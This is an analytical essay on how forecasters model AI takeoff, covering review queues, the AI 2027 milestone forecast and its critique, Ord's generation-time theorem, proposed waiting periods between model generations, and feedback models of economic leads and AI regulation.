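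In GATE, a single benevolent planner chooses investment for the whole world to maximize the long-run value of consumption. Epoch AI chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. An optional setting lowers research spending to reflect that investors don't capture all of its benefits, but the model still has only one decision-maker. Davidson and Houlden's model also excludes pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. A model with neither rivals nor pauses can't show whether a company would skip safety checks as its lead shrinks, or use a long lead to carry them out.

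## Event-based models of milestones, delays and queues

Training runs, safety checks and approvals take time, and a discrete-event model represents that time directly. The program keeps an event list, which contains each scheduled event and its date. It removes the earliest event, moves the clock straight to that date, updates whatever the event changes and schedules any follow-up events. It repeats this until the list is empty or the clock reaches a stopping date.

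In the earlier example of two companies that share one outside evaluator, the list starts with only the two submissions, on days 0 and 10. The program adds each test's end date when the test begins, so it adds the follower's end date on day 30, when the evaluator becomes free. It calculates nothing for the days between events.

If each test takes 20 or 40 days with equal probability, instead of always 30, the follower finishes on day 40 in a quarter of the runs, day 60 in half and day 80 in the rest. With a second evaluator, the follower would finish on day 30 or 50. Modelers call the evaluator a resource, something in limited supply that an item has to hold before it can move on. Computing clusters and expert reviewers are obvious candidates for resources in models of AI development.

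### Delays near full capacity

The simplest queue has one team that handles items one at a time, with arrivals at random moments and random handling times. The average time from arrival to completion is then

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

Suppose a team can review 10 AI models a month. If 8 arrive each month, a model spends an average of half a month waiting or under review. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 9.5 a month, that time quadruples to two months. A review takes three days, so nearly all of the two months is waiting. The average number of models waiting or under review rises from 4 to 19, and if arrivals reach 10 a month, the backlog grows without limit.

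A stock-and-flow model that uses average rates would show no backlog at 9.5 arrivals, because the team can handle 10. The delay comes from irregular arrivals and review times. If models arrived at even intervals and every review took three days, no model would wait. With random arrivals but identical reviews, the average time would be about one month. A modeler therefore needs to know how much arrivals and review times vary, as well as their averages.

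Under this formula, a regulator's review system can work well for years and then slow down sharply after a small rise in demand. A fairly small increase in capacity, from 10 to 11.5 reviews a month, brings the delay back to half a month if it comes early enough. But the formula gives the delay only after the queue has stabilized, which can take many months near full capacity, so early delays will be shorter than the eventual one.

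### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast as a chain of milestones

No published takeoff model appears to be a full discrete-event simulation, with dated events, limited resources and queues, although a thorough search might still find one. The closest models are milestone chains, in which the modeler lists a series of achievements, estimates how long each step takes and adds up the durations.

The best-known chain of milestones accompanies AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research. Then comes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research,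 and finally an artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more computing power. They then estimate how much AI would speed up software progress at each milestone by doing part of the research. The bracketed ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

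| Milestone | Human-only time to the next one | Speed-up from AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of zero | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | none | 2,000 | April 2028 |

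The simulation draws durations at random and lets the speed-up rise gradually between milestones. The central case can be checked by hand. If the speed-up rises from m₁ to m₂ by a constant percentage per unit of progress, a gap of H human-only years takes

H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar years. The three gaps then take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, so 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The published median is 13 months, mainly because some of the random durations are extremely long.

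The gap that would take humans the longest to cross takes the least calendar time, because the speed-up grows faster from one milestone to the next than the difficulty does. If every speed-up were half as large, the ten months would become twenty. The upper estimate for the last gap is a million years at human speed, which would still take 500 years at 2,000 times that speed, so the 80% interval for superintelligence, which starts in June 2027, extends beyond 2100.

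These inputs rest mostly on judgment. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly. They gave a 25% chance that developers need only new training environments, which would take humans about two years. They gave the other 60% to cases that would take about five years, either because the training needs much more computing power or because the missing skill is an unsolved scientific problem. Four outside forecasters at FutureSearch put the resulting calendar time at 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the original forecast. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", a reliance they consider unavoidable.

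Their reasoning about the fivefold speed-up comes close to a full event model. They describe research as a loop of writing code, running experiments, discussing results and choosing the next experiment, with several teams sharing the same computing power. A superhuman coder might write code about 100 times as fast, but the teams would still wait for experiments to finish. A discrete-event simulation could represent this loop and calculate the overall speed-up from the length of each step and the number of available chips. The forecast uses only the final figure of 5, so a reader can't see how the speed-up would change if, for example, the company doubled the computing power set aside for experiments.

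### A time horizon that reaches infinity by construction

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A companion timelines model estimated when it would arrive. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in AI time horizons (measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%) until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters put 45% of the weight on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the one before, and most of the rest on an ordinary exponential. The model then speeds up every curve to account for AI's own contribution to research.

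In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal published a long critique of this model. One of the main objections concerns the curve of ever-easier doublings. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it, all the doublings together take

t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d).

With a first doubling of five months and d = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI system that starts at 15 nanoseconds would become able to do tasks of any length on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes with the same settings. It would take 49 months to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then about five weeks to reach an infinite horizon.

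In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. This answers the nanosecond example well, because on their version of the curve, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would have taken about 177 years. However, the curve still reaches an infinite horizon 50 months from today.

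They defend the infinite time horizon on the grounds that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have one by definition. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such a system, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also argue that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on them should come in larger jumps. They think the original 45% was too low.

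The definitional argument is sound within limits. Forethought's 2026 paper on intelligence explosions makes a related point about the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable at the tasks in question. That is an ordinary achievement and needn't involve unlimited ability. But we can infer little from an infinite horizon at some level of compute about when the curve starts to bend or how sharply. The 50 months become 62.5 at d = 0.92, the median Lifland chose for the later model, and 100 at d = 0.95. Lifland also compared the curve with separate guesses about how hard each doubling would be, and found it too aggressive at short horizons, where all the data are.

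Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in the past. A programming error caused this. The speed-up was supposed to start at 1.1 and reach 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code took the geometric mean of these numbers for the halfway point, which gives 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.87. Correcting this line moved the median arrival date by nine months, and further corrections moved it by more. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They also agreed that several quite different curves fit the few available data points. This is probably the most important criticism, because fixing bugs can't resolve it.

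### Generation time and the end of the singularity

A self-improvement loop can reach infinity at a finite date only under conditions that neither the AI 2027 curve nor the continuous growth equation makes explicit. The philosopher Toby Ord works out these conditions in Forethought's paper, starting from the fact that every turn of the loop takes time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 meters away also builds in steps, each about a tenth of a second long. A continuous equation describes the sound well enough because nobody notices steps that short, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

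With separate steps, a difference equation replaces the differential equation:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

where Aₙ is the level after n turns of the loop. This can't reach infinity at any particular n, because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite total. A rule that would be explosive in continuous time, such as f(A) = A², now gives only doubly exponential growth.

The growth example with g = 1.2 changes a good deal if AI systems improve only once per generation, by an amount that depends on their level at the generation's start. With half-year generations and k = 1 as before, each step adds 0.5 × A^1.2.

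| Year | Continuous | Quarter-year generations | Half-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 33 | 19 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 201 | 72 |
| 5 | infinite | 2,411 | 372 |

Part of the difference is only that the half-year version starts more slowly. An analyst who had watched AI improve 3.1-fold in the first year would choose a larger k for that version, about 1.4, which raises its value to about 440 in year 4 and about 6,100 in year 5. Both versions then match the first year's growth, but they still differ by a factor of seven by year 4, and only one has a singularity.

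Ord next lets the generation time vary, with Tₙ as the length of the nth generation. If generations never get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any date, and there is no singularity. The same is true if they shrink too slowly. With Tₙ = 1/n years, generations become arbitrarily short, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so infinitely many generations never fit into a finite time. With Tₙ = 1/2ⁿ years, the sum is 1, so infinitely many generations fit into a single year.

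Ord's theorem puts the two requirements together. Growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times have a finite sum, and
- the gains in A have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many gains occur by any date, so their total is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed bound however many turns the loop completes. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, the loop completes infinitely many turns by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

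Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every time but has no singularity, because its generations shrink only as 1/n. A loop that adds just 1/n each time does have one if its generations shrink as 1/n^1.01. If both start from A = 1 with a first generation of one year, the second loop reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, and its A is only about 500 at year 100. The first passes 10^600 in just over two years. The theorem classifies behavior in the limit, so predicting the next few years requires the actual generation times.

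Doubling times are no substitute for generation times. Suppose that every generation lasts six months and that successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks, and it keeps halving. After five years A is still finite, at about 2^1023. In the AI 2027 curve, by contrast, every single doubling is shorter than the one before. A process with a minimum generation time could not follow such a curve all the way, so assuming the curve means assuming that generation times shrink toward zero.

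Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to keep shrinking without limit. Some improvement loops are quick, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it within seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains soon. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the current method of making chips would take decades. AI could shorten all of these times considerably, but each probably has some minimum. Once generation times reach their minimum, an AI that improves by a constant percentage per generation grows exponentially. Ord therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth while generation times fall, then very fast exponential growth, and eventually a plateau.

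Takeoff could still be fast. If AI research ran ten times as fast as with human researchers alone, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord says this could introduce many of the same dangers. The paper recommends requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Improvements that arrive at random

The takeoff model closest to a discrete-event simulation, from *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has a single type of event, an improvement that raises A. The model keeps the growth equation's average behavior, but improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits that get shorter as A rises. For instance, if each improvement doubles A and g = 1.39, the first doubling might take 4.5 months on average, and each later one 24% less time than the one before.

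The process always explodes if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, so randomness affects only the date. In this example, the explosion takes 19 months on average and between 10 and 32 months in 90% of cases. The forecast doesn't improve as the explosion approaches, because the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants to be ready in 95% of cases, has to start while the average wait is still at least 5.6 months.

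Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell this process from steady exponential growth. For error rates of 5%, their approximate formula gives about eight doublings, or 16.8 of the expected 19 months, even for an observer who sees every improvement and knows the initial rate. Real observers see much less, so waiting for clear statistical proof of an explosion isn't a workable policy under these assumptions.

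Any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research removes the explosion. With a delay of D months, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r every D months, so growth is doubly exponential but has no singularity, as in Ord's argument. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this delay from the share of each gain that survives the development pipeline and appears in a validated successor. The two require different remedies because a longer delay only postpones a gain's effect on further research, while a smaller share weakens the feedback loop.

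### A waiting period between generations

A law could impose a minimum generation time even if technology doesn't. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

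If everything else in the cycle took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Training and testing reduce these numbers. For example, adding a 60-day training run to a 60-day wait leaves about three generations a year. Any fixed wait meets the condition in Ord's theorem for ruling out singular growth, provided that all self-improvement passes through models that have to wait.

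However, the rule limits the number of generations, not the progress in each. Four generations in a year multiply the software level by 16 if each doubles it, and by 10,000 if each raises it tenfold. Companies might respond to a wait by making each step larger, which would leave less opportunity to learn from systems of intermediate strength.

How long the wait delays AI progress depends on how much research continues during it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as inadequate and assumes that six more generations lead to a critical level of capability. If research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 days would add 360. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's latest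 takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. These delays are shorter because companies continue their research during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

Suppose a new model does research s times as fast as its predecessor. A company that has to keep using the predecessor for W days loses W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress. For a 60-day wait, that is about 5 days if the new model is 10% faster, 30 if it is twice as fast and 54 if it is ten times as fast. The wait therefore delays progress only a little when models improve in small steps and much more when they improve in large ones. This is a sensible property for a safety rule, but it gives companies a reason to release many small upgrades that might not count as a much stronger model.

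Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't, and on the available modeling they are probably right. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the plan as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The case for the 60-day wait is stronger if it is meant to give evaluators time with each new model, but a fixed wait doesn't guarantee that they finish. If evaluators were as busy as the review team in the queue example at 9.5 models a month, the average review would take the full 60 days, and many models would go into use before their reviews were finished.

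### Orders, durations and steps that may not hold

Event models need more detail than equations that track totals, and modelers have to make up much of it, including how events are ordered. The definitions in the AI 2027 chain guarantee that a superhuman researcher can't precede a superhuman coder, because coding is part of research, but progress toward a later milestone could still begin before the earlier one is reached. Two gaps that would each take humans alone ten years take twenty years in sequence but only ten if researchers can work on both at once. AI might also acquire good research judgment while its coding is still patchy, in which case research would speed up well before the first milestone in the chain.

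Durations may also depend on each other. Suppose a chain has three gaps, each lasting 3 or 12 months with equal probability. It finishes within nine months only if all three gaps are short. The chance of that is 12.5% if the draws are independent, but 50% if a common cause, such as a chip shortage, makes the gaps all long or all short. The average total is 22.5 months either way, so a modeler who checks only the average will miss the difference, which is largest for the very fast takeoffs that people worry about most.

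Modelers often choose the shape of each distribution for convenience. Li and colleagues use exponential waiting times, which have no memory: after five months of waiting for an improvement that takes six months on average, the expected remaining wait is still six months. That may suit a scientific breakthrough, but a training run scheduled for six months has one month left at that point. Modelers also choose the size of an improvement. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the explosion date is 37% of its average, but if each is 5%, with the same growth exponent, it is about 10%. The history of AI doesn't settle what counts as one improvement, so a forecaster could make the date look nearly certain or very uncertain through a choice that seems purely technical. Running the simulation another 10,000 times would give a more precise estimate of the spread for a given improvement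 size, but it wouldn't show which size is right.

Finally, AI might remove some steps altogether, whereas modelers who list coding, experiments, a training run and a review normally assume that AI makes each step faster. If developers updated a single model continuously instead of training successors, there would be no point at which one generation ends and the next begins. Anthropic's 14 days, which start when the company has finished training a model, would then never start.

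## Feedback models of lasting leads and of regulation

Besides software and chips, the stocks in a system dynamics model can represent the gaps between two rival countries or the public's level of concern about AI. Modelers have used stocks like these to study whether an early lead will last and whether regulation can keep up with AI.

The RAND economist Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading bloc and a following bloc once AI can do all the work that people do. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn this advantage into political or military dominance.

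### How the gaps feed each other

Sytsma tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centers and energy needed to run AI, and the capital gap covers other productive assets, such as factories. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal.

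Better technology makes AI worth deploying more widely, and wide deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for hardware, and hardware limits how much AI a bloc can deploy. The follower also copies the leader, which tends to close every gap between them.

The core of the model needs only the technology gap T and the deployment gap D. After the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful,

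dT/dt = a × D − c_T × T

dD/dt = b × T − c_D × D.

Here a is the strength of learning from deployment, b is how strongly better quality increases deployment, and c_T and c_D are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. (Sytsma writes these with β, ρ and λ, but β and λ already have other meanings in Jones's law.) If both gaps tend to close, the lead grows without limit when

a × b > c_T × c_D.

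The technology gap widens if the rate of learning from deployment (a) times the rate at which quality increases deployment (b) exceeds the product of the two closing rates (c_T and c_D). With the technology gap held at T, the deployment gap settles at b × T / c_D. Learning then adds a × b × T / c_D a year to the technology gap and copying removes c_T × T, so the gap widens if a × b / c_D is greater than c_T.

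Suppose both closing rates are 0.2 a year, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years without feedback. The product of the closing rates is 0.04. If the two feedbacks are 0.3 each, their product is 0.09, which is larger, so the blocs diverge. If the feedbacks are 0.15 each, their product is 0.0225 and the blocs converge. Suppose also that the leader starts with a twofold lead in both technology and deployment. In the diverging case, its technology lead is fourfold after seven years and about 170-fold after 20, because the lead grows doubly exponentially. In the converging case, the lead falls to 1.3-fold after 20 years.

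Sytsma also allows the technology gap to widen by itself, because better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower can copy. The closing rate c_T is then negative and the blocs always diverge, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's more original result is that a lead can become decisive without an intelligence explosion, through a "development flywheel", even though technology keeps leaking to the follower.

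A shortage of hardware changes the loop. Once the leader wants to run more AI than its chips allow, learning depends on the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap, and the hardware gap depends on income. If m is how strongly an income lead speeds up hardware investment, c_H is the rate at which the hardware gap closes, and other capital adjusts quickly, the condition for divergence becomes

a × m > c_T × (c_H − m).

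With closing rates of 0.2 and m = 0.05, learning from deployment has to exceed 0.6. With m = 0.1, it only has to exceed 0.2. So a bottleneck slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader can outspend the follower on chips. In Sytsma's illustrative case of a "stable gap", the closing rates are 0.15 and the feedbacks are 0.2 and 0.4. The product of the feedbacks is 0.08, well above the product of the closing rates, 0.0225, so the lead would grow without limit if the shortage of chips didn't contain it.

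The capital gap matters less. Sytsma gives capital a 30% share of income, so if capital adjusts slowly, a technology lead at first produces only 70% of its eventual effect on the log income gap. Slow adjustment delays divergence but can't prevent it while hardware is plentiful.

### 4,000 simulations

Sytsma didn't try to estimate the inputs precisely, and instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation with wide ranges. These are the main ones:

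| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's own growth rate | −0.30 to 0.50 a year | Obsolescence of research; a takeoff estimate for the upper end |
| Deployment gap's own growth rate | −0.36 to −0.09 a year | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's own growth rate | −0.37 to −0.10 a year | Building times for chip factories and data centers |
| Learning from deployment (a) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
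| Deployment from quality (b) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Hardware investment from income (m) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending up to wartime mobilization |
| AI's productivity relative to a human | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and assumed efficiency |

A negative growth rate means the gap tends to close. The two feedbacks have the widest ranges and the least evidence. If *a* is at the upper end of its range, a leader with twice the follower's deployment would double its technology lead every year, ignoring any copying.

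The leader also gets a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside factors widen the technology, deployment and hardware gaps by up to 1 a year each. At the maximum rate, two years of widening produces a sevenfold lead in each. Sytsma simulated each head start with both fast and slow capital adjustment, for 4,000 runs in total, each lasting 20 years. The table averages the results across the two capital settings.

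| Head start | Converges | Diverges, income gap under 100-fold | Reaches a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the blocs diverge, but it makes extreme gaps more common. Fast capital adjustment also makes extreme gaps more common, with 54% of runs reaching a 100-fold gap, compared with 47% when capital adjusts slowly.

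### What the outcome shares measure

Most of the 79% in this table follows from the input ranges, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that an early lead becomes decisive. Sytsma draws both feedbacks evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. The opposing product of closing rates can't exceed 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11, and when both gaps tend to close it averages only 0.034. Also, 62.5% of the range for the technology gap's own growth rate is above zero, and draws from that part diverge whatever the other inputs are.

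If hardware were always plentiful, only about 5% of draws would converge. Sytsma reports that 20% to 24% do, depending on the setting. Hardware shortages explain the difference, since applying the condition for scarce hardware to the same ranges gives about 20%. A reader could therefore have predicted this share from the table of ranges without running the simulation.

The 100-fold gaps depend even more on one range. Of the 2,024 runs that reached such a gap, 1,942 had a technology gap that widened by itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a self-widening technology gap, so roughly 78% of those draws reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If Sytsma had stopped the range at zero, the overall share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap would have fallen from 51% to around 5%, and more than half of all runs would have converged.

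Sytsma's reported robustness checks don't address this because they all keep the same range for the technology gap. The results barely change when the checks lower the 100-fold threshold, vary capital's share of income and its depreciation rate, or move the inputs of the illustrative cases by 20%.

Some of the runs classed as "decisive" produce only modest leads. In the runs that diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. These runs count as decisive because the equations would eventually drive the blocs apart if conditions stayed the same for much longer than anyone can foresee.

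Sytsma says the runs aren't forecasts. They use wide input ranges to map which regimes are possible and which feedbacks produce them, and Sytsma warns against concluding that decisive advantages are inevitable. This is the right way to read the simulation, and the model does establish that a lead can become self-reinforcing through several routes. However, Sytsma also describes decisive outcomes as "common", which is true only of the sampled runs. Estimating how often they would occur in the real world would require evidence on how likely the different inputs are.

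Two of the 100-fold runs came from the development flywheel alone, while 80 came from the loop in which income pays for hardware. Leads that begin with the flywheel usually run short of hardware as deployment grows, and then depend on reinvestment. The condition with a and b is therefore a better guide to how a lead starts to widen than to what sustains it for 20 years.

### Intervening after a fivefold lead

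For the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma then tested what the follower could achieve by intervening once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains. The medium version cuts learning from deployment and hardware investment by 20% each, tightens the hardware bottleneck by 40%, and lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by 0.04 and the hardware gap's by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's foreign markets, for example through standards and procurement rules. Its medium version cuts the deployment that results from quality by 20% and learning by 10%, and makes the deployment gap close slightly faster. The weak and strong versions of both interventions make changes 0.5 and 1.5 times as large.

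The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years. The average delay in the runs that still reached one is in parentheses.

| Runs and policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, denial | 3% (0.4 years) | 6% (0.9) | 12% (1.3) |
| Intelligence explosion, containment | 0.3% (0) | 0.6% (0) | 0.8% (0.1) |
| No explosion, denial | 30% (2.6) | 67% (4.9) | 93% (6.9) |
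| No explosion, containment | 10% (0.4) | 14% (0.8) | 19% (1.3) |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion generally resists intervention once it is under way, while a lead based on accumulation doesn't. The claim about accumulation rests on only about 80 runs. The claim about an intelligence explosion depends on how strong the simulated policy is. The policy lowers the technology gap's growth rate by 0.04, but that rate can be as high as 0.5, so it stays positive in about nine out of ten draws and the policy is almost bound to fail. Sytsma presents the policies as stylized packages and doesn't estimate their size from real export controls, so the table doesn't show whether a stronger policy is available.

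Sytsma also finds that the timing of the follower's action may matter more than its force. This fits the intelligence-explosion runs, where strong denial prevents about 25% of the 100-fold gaps if it begins early, about twice as many as if it begins at the fivefold mark. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial works about equally well there from any of the early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark triples the success rate.

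Neither bloc makes choices in the model, so the leader never retaliates or speeds up in anticipation of controls. (A separate RAND report treats such choices as a prisoner's dilemma.) Sytsma also assumes that advanced AI works reliably and stays under human control, so an accident can't interrupt the leader's progress.

### A missing loop

The rates in Sytsma's equations are constant, so the follower catches up at the same percentage rate whether it is 10% or a hundredfold behind. In reality, a large gap leaves more to copy and gives the follower a stronger reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catching up sped up as the gap grew, the gap would often become very large but finite instead of growing without limit. In the earlier example with feedbacks of 0.3, if each closing rate starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 for every unit of the gap, the twofold lead levels off at about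 2.7-fold instead of passing 170-fold. One additional loop can therefore reverse the conclusion without any change to the original inputs, though nobody knows whether the rate would rise that much, and a follower that is losing income might find it harder to catch up.

The classic example of such a reversal concerns *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, lists the model's five stocks as population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Growth in the model ended in collapse. The economist William Nordhaus published a critique in 1973 and summarized it in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. Forrester's model had no technological progress and no prices to make people save a resource as it ran out. It also assumed that population grows faster as people get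 richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. Nordhaus said that correcting the population loop alone gave entirely different results. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, later showed in a simple growth model that living standards rise instead of falling if technology improves by more than 0.25% a year. The historical rate in developed countries is 1% to 2%. Forrester's successors doubled the stock of resources in their sensitivity tests, but this couldn't reveal the effect of technology, which stayed constant in every run. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, defended the original model. In a passage that Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) quotes approvingly, Forrester objects that Nordhaus compared a single relationship from the model with historical data in which other variables were changing too. That is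 a reasonable defense of the population equation, but it doesn't answer the point about technology. By 1992 Nordhaus agreed that theory couldn't rule out collapse and that the dispute was ultimately empirical.

### A model of pausing AI

Most takeoff models also leave out the feedback loop of regulation. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for AI safety research projects, made regulation central to a system dynamics model of what it would take to limit or pause AI development. The team built the model in Insight Maker, a tool for drawing and simulating stocks and flows, mainly so that activists and policymakers could experiment with it.

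As in the takeoff models, AI capabilities reinforce themselves, here partly by attracting investment. More capable AI also helps safety research, which competes with capabilities research over what gets applied. As capabilities advance, they cause present harms and raise the risk of losing control of AI later. Both increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capabilities. Activists speed up the step from grievance to regulation, while companies with a stake in AI obstruct it. In another reinforcing loop, the more the economy depends on AI, the more money there is for lobbying against a pause.

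The path from harm to regulation has many steps, and the signal weakens or arrives late at each one. The team therefore values anything that shortens the path. For example, a seemingly weak transparency law could be important if it let governments respond to the next incident much sooner. The team also looks for steps that amplify the signal, such as the public reacting more strongly than the incident justifies, or politicians acting before voters demand it.

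The clearest result comes from a much smaller companion model with only a growing capacity and a limiter. The gap between the two drives both the growth of capacity and the growth of the limiter. Capacity levels off only if the gap strengthens the limiter faster than it accelerates capacity. If the two rates are equal, capacity grows in a straight line, and if the limiter responds more slowly, capacity grows exponentially. Equations of this form behave that way:

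dP/dt = u × (P − R)

dR/dt = v × (P − R),

where P is capacity, R is the limiter, u is the acceleration rate and v is the response rate. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap P − R grows at the rate u − v, so it shrinks only if v is larger than u.

According to the team, all the other variables affect only the timing and the level at which capacity stops growing, not the shape of the curve. But that level may matter most. Let P start at 1 and R at zero, with u = 0.5 a year. Capacity then levels off at 2 if v = 1, and at 6 if v = 0.6. The team's condition is necessary for growth to stop, and both responses satisfy it, but if AI became uncontrollable at 3, only the faster response would stop growth in time. If regulators did nothing for the first two years, the final levels would be 2.7 times as high, and neither response would keep capacity below 3.

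This supports the team's concern about delays. Hecox similarly argues that critics in the dispute over world models relied on people to adapt without explaining why their argument left out the time it takes to recognize a problem.

### Incidents as a steady rate

Public concern about AI often jumps after a major incident makes headlines. The team's model uses only continuous variables, so it replaces these incidents with an average incident rate, which the team acknowledges is somewhat artificial.

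If major incidents happen at random times, once every two years on average, there is a 22% chance that none happens in the first three years and regulators feel no pressure from them. In the smoothed model, every run has built up one and a half incidents' worth of concern by then. Smoothing also removes the difference between one scandal that dominates the news for a month and dozens of minor harms that nobody connects. This is a serious drawback because the team sees visible incidents as a way to break the lobbying loop, and expects the speed of the response to them to be among the strongest influences on the outcome. A discrete-event version could show how often an incident comes early enough to help.

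The team hasn't yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the inputs systematically to see which results hold. It calls this the natural next step and says it lacked the time and suitable tools. Until then, its ranking of which influences matter most is a judgment based on the structure of the diagram. Users can move the sliders themselves, but trying a few settings doesn't test the inputs systematically.

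Such a test is more important because the team reconsidered the model's logic when the simulation produced an outcome they found implausible. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it may also have removed surprising predictions that were correct. It also means that plausible-looking curves aren't independent evidence for the model.

### Exact numbers for vague concepts

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that precise numbers make poorly understood concepts look settled. The AI Safety Camp model is clearly open to this objection because it puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 for capabilities means AI that fully matches human abilities. No one has a unit for public grievance, so a value of 0.6 may look like a measurement when it is only an impression. The companion model subtracts the limiter from capacity, which makes sense only if both have the same unit.

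The complaint is at least as old as Forrester's models. Nordhaus told Oltmans that the computer gave predictions of doom a dignity they would have lacked coming from a person. In another early critique, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) examined what numbers contribute to the accuracy of a model like Forrester's and concluded that its developers had generally overstated its value as a policy tool.

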